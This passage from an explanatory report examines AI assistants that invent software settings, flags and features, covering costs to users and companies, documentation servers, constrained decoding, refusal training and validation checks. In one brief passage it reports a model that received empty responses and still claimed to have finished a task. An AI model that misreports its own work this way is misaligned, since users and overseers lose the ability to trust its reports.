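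*Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* accepts Willison's ranking but draws a different conclusion. Krycho argues that if a model gets something as easy to check as a method's name wrong, developers have good reason to expect subtler mistakes elsewhere, so it is sensible for them to lose confidence in the tool.

This is reasonable advice for a single answer, but an answer without invented names can still be wrong in other ways. In the Terraform tests by Nekrasov and colleagues, schema entries more than doubled the share of GPT-4o's files that were valid but hardly changed the share of valid files that met the request.

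### Measured costs and anecdotes

Most tests of AI answers count errors, not the hours or money that people lose to them. Estimating those losses from a rate of invented settings requires knowing how many people apply the answers, how soon they notice a problem and what the setting was supposed to do.

Althoubi measured silent failures directly, but in edits to program files rather than invented settings. The test used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each intended change was correct, but the file could change slightly before the edit took effect, as happens when two people work on it. When lines had shifted by one, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without producing an error.

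Edits that quoted the text to replace did much better. With exact matching and a rule to refuse unclear cases, none silently changed the wrong place. When the program accepted approximate matches, 2.3% of single edits did. This matters for support answers because an assistant may tell a user to replace "line 40" of a configuration file. The result does not show how often invented flags or keys fail silently.

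The best experimental evidence about users comes from the small PowerPoint and Excel study by Khurana and colleagues. It shows that bad instructions confuse people, but it doesn't show how much of the confusion came from nonexistent menu options.

The sshd examples show that an unknown option name can prevent a server from starting, but they are not evidence that an AI answer has caused an outage. cPanel's two cases were typing errors, and Savola was worried about outdated options.

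A simple calculation shows why the share of silent failures matters even without reliable cost figures. Let *L* be the average cost of an invention that the software rejects, and *S* the average cost of one that fails silently. Silent failures account for most of the total cost if their share of all inventions is greater than

```
L / ( L + S )
```

Suppose a rejected setting wastes 10 minutes and a silent failure wastes an average of one hour. Silent failures then account for most of the lost time if they make up more than 14% of invented settings. If the average silent failure wastes 20 hours, the threshold falls to 0.8%. These times are hypothetical, and the average for silent failures is much harder to estimate than the time lost to a rejected setting because it has to include the many cases in which nothing bad happens.

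The calculation also affects Willison's argument. When agents correct their own errors, rejected names do less damage, which lowers *L* and makes silent failures a larger share of the remaining damage. Invented names could therefore become less of a nuisance while the ones that still cause harm become harder to see.

### Costs to software makers

Companies can lose time when an assistant describes features their software lacks. Users may contact support, report a fault or blame the company for a broken promise. In the WordPress case, support had to tell a customer that the settings its own AI bot had named did not exist.

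A better-documented case concerns Soundslice, a website for learning and practising music. Its scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) gives the developer's account.

Over a few months, Holovaty noticed screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the scanner's error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters, which the scanner was not designed to read. After weeks of being unable to explain the uploads, Holovaty experimented with ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played.

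Soundslice had never supported ASCII tablature. The company considered adding notices that told users to ignore ChatGPT's advice, but instead wrote an importer and changed the scanner's text to tell users about it. Holovaty says the importer had been near the bottom of the list of software planned for 2025.

The false claim took up development time at Soundslice and gave new users a poor first impression. It also steadily brought in potential customers and revealed demand for a feature. Holovaty asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" He was glad to help users but felt that the company had been forced into the decision.

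Holovaty does not say how many people uploaded tablature or how long the importer took to build, so it is unknown how much work the invented feature caused. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* used the phrase "gaslight driven development" for the episode. The AI Incident Database's *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025) is a copy of Holovaty's post filed as an incident report, so it is not a second source for the events.

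Building the feature made sense for Soundslice because ChatGPT's description was clear and the result was useful. Willison remarked that it was also easier than persuading OpenAI to correct ChatGPT. A company could not do the same if an assistant described a feature that was impossible, unsafe or too expensive.

The developer Steve Yegge went further with Beads, a tool that coding agents use to track their tasks. In a passage from January 2026 that Willison quotes, Yegge says he watched what agents tried to do with the tool and added whatever they attempted. After four months, Beads had more than 100 subcommands, many with subcommands of their own, aliases and alternative spellings. Yegge says that nearly every guess an agent makes is now correct, but the passage gives no error rates from before or after the changes.

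This approach turns invented settings into real ones, so it can remove the error for everyone who uses the new version. Users of older versions will still get an error.

The developer also has more names to document, test and keep working in later releases. Yegge says the complicated interface is meant for agents, not people, so its size is less of a problem for Beads than it would be for a program that administrators use by hand. A guessed name must also have one obvious meaning. If some agents expect `--clean` to delete temporary files and others expect it to delete everything, accepting the flag would replace a harmless error with a command that sometimes destroys data.

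## What prevents invented settings or catches them in time?

Access to current documentation prevents many invented settings, and software that blocks unknown names while the model writes can prevent all of them. Neither guarantees that the recommended setting does what the user wants. If an invented setting gets through, a strict parser or a trial run will usually catch it before it does damage. With a lenient parser, the administrator has to test whether the software's behaviour has changed.

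### Looking up the documentation first

An assistant connected to a documentation server can look up a setting before recommending it. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. The model sends a search, receives the matching pages and writes its answer with those pages in its input.

HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, has made its own MCP server generally available, according to InfoQ's *Terraform MCP Server Enables AI Assistants to Interact with Terraform Infrastructure* (2026). HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server overview* claims the server ensures accurate, up-to-date configurations, but gives no measurements. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server updates* acknowledges that the AI sometimes guesses instead of querying the server, and advises users of some editors to start their prompts with `#terraform`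 to force a lookup.

NixOS, a version of Linux whose users describe the whole system in configuration files, has a similar server. MCP-NixOS's *Model Context Protocol server for NixOS, Home Manager, and nix-darwin resources* lists more than 130,000 packages and 23,000 options. In a forum post, *MCP-NixOS*, the developer says the tool keeps AI from hallucinating packages or options. There appears to be no published test of that claim.

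The best measurement comes from Jouini, who gave two models access to Terraform documentation through MCP. Each file had to pass `terraform validate`, then `terraform plan`, then a policy that tests whether the file meets the request. The table shows where the 186 files failed.

| Model and help given | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed policy | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
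| GPT-4o, request alone | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 (41%) |
| GPT-4o, documentation server | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 (70%) |
| GPT-4o, the same with up to three retries | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 (84%) |
| Qwen 7B, request alone | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 (14%) |
| Qwen 7B, pages fetched once in advance | 98 | 15 | 12 | 61 (33%) |
| Qwen 7B, documentation server | 82 | 10 | 15 | 79 (42%) |

With the server, GPT-4o failed validation about as often as the newer GPT-5.4 did without it (27 files versus 28). Some of the gain may come from letting the models search several times before answering. Qwen did better when it chose its own searches than when a program fetched the pages in advance, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

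Documentation seems to help most with features newer than the model's training data. *Agent-Diff* (2026) gives an example from the file-storage company Box, which introduced a feature called Hubs in July 2025, after the training cutoff of most of the tested models. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature, Collections, received empty responses and reported that it had finished the task. With the relevant pages, it used the right calls and completed the task.

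The latest documentation can still mislead someone with an older release, so querying the user's own system is safer. The command `kubectl explain pod.spec.containers.securityContext` lists the fields the user's Kubernetes cluster accepts, and `terraform providers schema -json` prints the schema of the provider versions a project uses.

A documentation server may also do more than provide documentation. HashiCorp's can create, update and delete workspaces, the units in which its cloud service manages infrastructure. An administrator who wants only documentation can restrict the server with the `--toolsets` flag.

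### Blocking names that are not in the schema

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing an invented name at all. It works like this:

1. A program turns the schema into a set of permitted names. Chen and colleagues store them in a prefix tree, where names that begin with the same tokens share a branch.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. The program sets the probability of each token that would lead to an unknown name to zero. This is called masking.
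4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. The model selects a token, and the process repeats until the name is complete.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule for steps 3 and 4, which amounts to

```
new probability = old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens
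```

Take the earlier question about a nonexistent nginx directive that would send an email before a certificate expires. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each name as a single token, with these made-up probabilities:

| Name | In the schema? | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ssl_expiry_email` | No | 0.60 | 0 |
| `ssl_certificate` | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 |
| `ssl_stapling` | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 |
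| All other names considered | No | 0.25 | 0 |

The model now has to recommend a real directive, and neither of the two sends email. nginx would have rejected `ssl_expiry_email` with an error message, but it will accept either of the real directives if the values are valid, so in this case masking has replaced an obvious error with a silent failure.

Masking can also make a model choose the wrong name when the right one exists. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to compute the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The model gave the outdated name `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.4%, the correct `linalg.matrix_rank` 19.2%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, 0.2%. With masking, the probability of `matrix_power` rose to 57.7%.

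This happened because the program checks one token at a time. It allowed `matrix`, since some real names begin that way, and then blocked `rank`. By then the model could only finish a different name that started with `matrix_`. The imaginary program with `max_connections` and `retry_limit` would have the same problem, because a model that had begun with `max` could no longer write `retry_limit`.

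AdapTrack solves this by letting the model go back. When masking removes most of the probability on a branch, the program usually discards the earlier token and tries another. On a test designed to provoke the problem, its accuracy was up to 4.6 times that of ordinary constrained decoding. On code from GitHub, the largest improvement was 39%.

*DocCGen* (Pimparkhede, Kammakomati and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for languages that system administrators use. The system searches for the tool that fits the request, then restricts the model's output to a template from that tool's documentation. When the model writes a hyphen in a Bash command, the system allows only that tool's flags. In an Ansible file, it uses the indentation to determine which keys to allow.

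The researchers tested StarCoder2-3B on Ansible modules excluded from its additional training. Constrained decoding raised the share of files that fitted the schema from 7% to 59%, but a score for agreement with the reference solution reached only 20%. For Bash tools the model had not trained on, the share of exactly correct commands rose from 8% to 10%. The search found the right Bash tool only 38% of the time, so the system often constrained the model to the wrong program's template.

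Newer results are better but show the same limit. In the web-request tests by Maninger and colleagues, masking eliminated invented names and raised the average share of correct whole requests from 13% to 28%. Code Llama 70B improved from 30% to 50%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o without masking. The best result, 67%, came from a model with both masking and documentation. On the tasks from GitHub, however, masking made 6 of 23 models worse at writing whole requests.

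Their prototype was also slow, producing 7 to 10 tokens per second instead of about 30, but Maninger and colleagues cite other implementations that add almost no delay. The method also needs control over the model's token probabilities, which is a more lasting restriction. Outside developers have that control with open models, but with a closed model they depend on what the provider offers.

*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system based on GPT-5 scored 74.0% on Terraform with constrained decoding and 64.9% without it. These figures need confirmation, because the caption of the main results table calls the system's scores "placeholder values".

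A developer can reduce the risk of a valid but wrong answer by adding an option such as `no_matching_setting` to the permitted output. In Usman's tests, such an option stopped GPT-5.5 from making up answers. It helps only with models that choose it, however, and some open models rarely did.

### Training models to decline

Developers can train a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. One method is to ask it many questions with known answers, find the ones it gets wrong, and train it to answer "I don't know" to those. It may then also decline questions it could have answered correctly.

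Suppose a model answers 100 questions about settings, 80 correctly and 20 with an invented name. After training, it declines 23 of them, including 15 it would have got wrong and 8 it would have got right. The share of its answers that contain an invented name falls from 20% to 6.5% (5 of 77), but users lose 8 correct answers.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the software. With a strict parser, a wrong guess may waste only a few minutes, so the lost answers could matter more. For a security setting in a lenient program, preventing 15 invented settings is probably worth losing eight good answers.

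A model that declines more questions does not necessarily invent less in the answers it gives. In Churilov's package test, GPT-5.4-mini declined far more questions than Claude Haiku 4.5 but invented packages in a larger share of the answers it attempted. A refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model declines the right questions.

Training on correct examples is another approach, but adding more examples does not always help. When Kozachok and colleagues doubled the training set of their small Kubernetes model to 2,000 examples, including some aimed at earlier mistakes, the share of manifests that passed their checks fell from 82% to 78.5%. They did not train the model to decline to answer, so the experiment does not show what drawbacks that would have.

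When an assistant with access to documentation is unsure of a setting's name, looking it up is better than declining to answer. If the lookup finds nothing, the assistant can say which sources it searched and answer the parts of the question it can support.

### Gates and dry runs

A check can still stop an invented setting after the assistant has answered. Althoubi proposes a two-level gate for agents that run shell commands. The gate blocks a command if the shell cannot parse it or the program does not exist. If a flag is missing from the help text, the gate only warns. In the test described earlier, it blocked half of all invalid commands.

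However, the half the gate blocked contained no invalid flags. An agent that ignores warnings would still run a command with an invented flag. For commands that delete or overwrite data, it would be safer to stop until a person has looked up the flag.

Althoubi writes that the gate can never block a valid command, but also that the program lookup misses aliases and shell functions, which are shortcuts users define themselves. The gate therefore has to let these through to avoid blocking valid commands.

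Althoubi's guard for file edits applies a change only if it finds one clear match for the text to replace. In 8,320 trials, it silently changed the wrong place once, but its strictness also meant that it applied fewer edits. When files had shifted slightly, it applied 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a method that accepted approximate matches.

Much server software has its own check:

| Software | Check | What it can miss |
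|---|---|---|
| nginx | `nginx -t` | A real directive that does the wrong job |
| sshd | `sshd -t` | A valid setting that locks out some users |
| systemd | `systemd-analyze verify shop.service` | Unknown options produce warnings, which are easy to overlook |
| PostgreSQL | The `pg_file_settings` view | Invented names that contain a dot |
| Terraform | `terraform validate`, then `terraform plan` | Errors that appear only when the cloud company creates the resource |
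| Kubernetes | `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f shop.yaml` | Errors that appear only when the container starts |

The last two rows include a dry run, which shows what a change would do without making it. The Kubernetes dry run needs the `server` option because `--dry-run=client` does not submit the manifest to the cluster. Kozachok and colleagues left the server-side dry run for future work, so some of the 183 manifests that passed their checks might still fail on a real cluster.

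An assistant can also invent a dry-run flag. If a program ignores unknown flags, it would ignore an invented `--dry-run` and make the change for real, so the user should look up the flag before running the command.

Jouini's results show that a schema check misses some errors. With the documentation server, 159 of GPT-4o's files passed validation, but 28 of those failed planning or the policy check. The benchmark caused some of these failures. For example, four of its tasks need a file that the test environment does not supply.

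When a check fails, an agent can send the error message back to the model. With up to three retries, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 70% to 84%. Most tasks passed within two attempts, while 16% used up all of them. Jouini points out that Terraform's error message identifies a wrong name without supplying the right one, so a model that hasn't learned the correct name may keep guessing.

Automatic repair can leave a configuration valid but insecure. If the program that Ghorab and colleagues built deleted the invented field `disallowRoot` from a pod's manifest, the manifest would be valid, but the container could still run as root. Their evaluation also uses security scanners, which would catch this only if they had a rule for it.

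### A routine for administrators

An administrator can combine these checks in a short routine:

1. Find the installed version and include it in the question. This misses differences between builds, such as a copy of nginx without the HTTPS module.
2. Look up every name in that version's help text, schema or manual. This misses real settings that are wrong for the task, and incomplete help text can make a real flag look invented.
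3. Save a copy of the current configuration and, on a remote server, keep a second login session open. The copy cannot bring back data that a command has deleted.
4. Run the software's own check in its strictest mode, then a dry run if it has one. This misses invented names that the program is designed to accept.
5. Apply the change to a test machine or a single server, and read the log. This misses problems that appear only under normal traffic.
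6. Test the result, for example by trying to start a container as root. This misses situations that the test does not reproduce.

The fourth step may be enough for a cosmetic change to a website. The sixth step matters most for access rules, backups and log retention, because a mistake in these settings may otherwise go unnoticed until someone needs the protection or the data.

### What software makers can change

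Nearly all of these safeguards rely on a list of valid settings, so developers can help most by publishing a schema for every release. Otherwise, other people have to reconstruct the list. Pimparkhede and colleagues extracted flags from manual pages, and gaps in a similar list caused all the false alarms in Althoubi's test. Maninger and colleagues, by contrast, could automatically convert 34 published web-service schemas into decoding rules.

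Strict parsing exposes an invented name immediately, but it can break software that has to work across versions. Suppose a company shares one configuration file among servers that it upgrades one at a time. If the file contains a new setting, an older server with a strict parser will refuse to start, while one with a lenient parser will start without the new feature. Add-ons cause a similar problem, since the main program's developers cannot list all their settings in advance.

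Developers can allow for these cases without accepting every unknown name. Docker Compose reserves the prefix `x-` for users' own additions. OpenSSH's `IgnoreUnknown` option lets users list the unknown names its login client should ignore. A program could also be strict only about security settings, where starting without the requested protection may be worse than not starting.

When Terraform rejects a name that resembles a real one, its error message suggests a correction, but many invented names are too different from the real ones for this to work. A spelling comparison would be unlikely to match `disallowRoot` with `runAsNonRoot`, for example. Error messages that listed the names valid at that point in the file would help both people and models more. In Jain and colleagues' test, a short list of parameters was almost as useful to the model as the full documentation.

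A program should suggest a correction without applying it, unlike GNU `tar`, which accepts `--remove` as an abbreviation of `--remove-files`. Developers who use Python's standard `argparse` library can turn off abbreviations with `allow_abbrev=False`.

Programs that must accept unknown keys could at least report which settings they use. The command `sshd -T` prints the settings that sshd would apply, including defaults. A similar command in a more lenient program could list every key in the configuration file that no component has read, which would expose invented keys.
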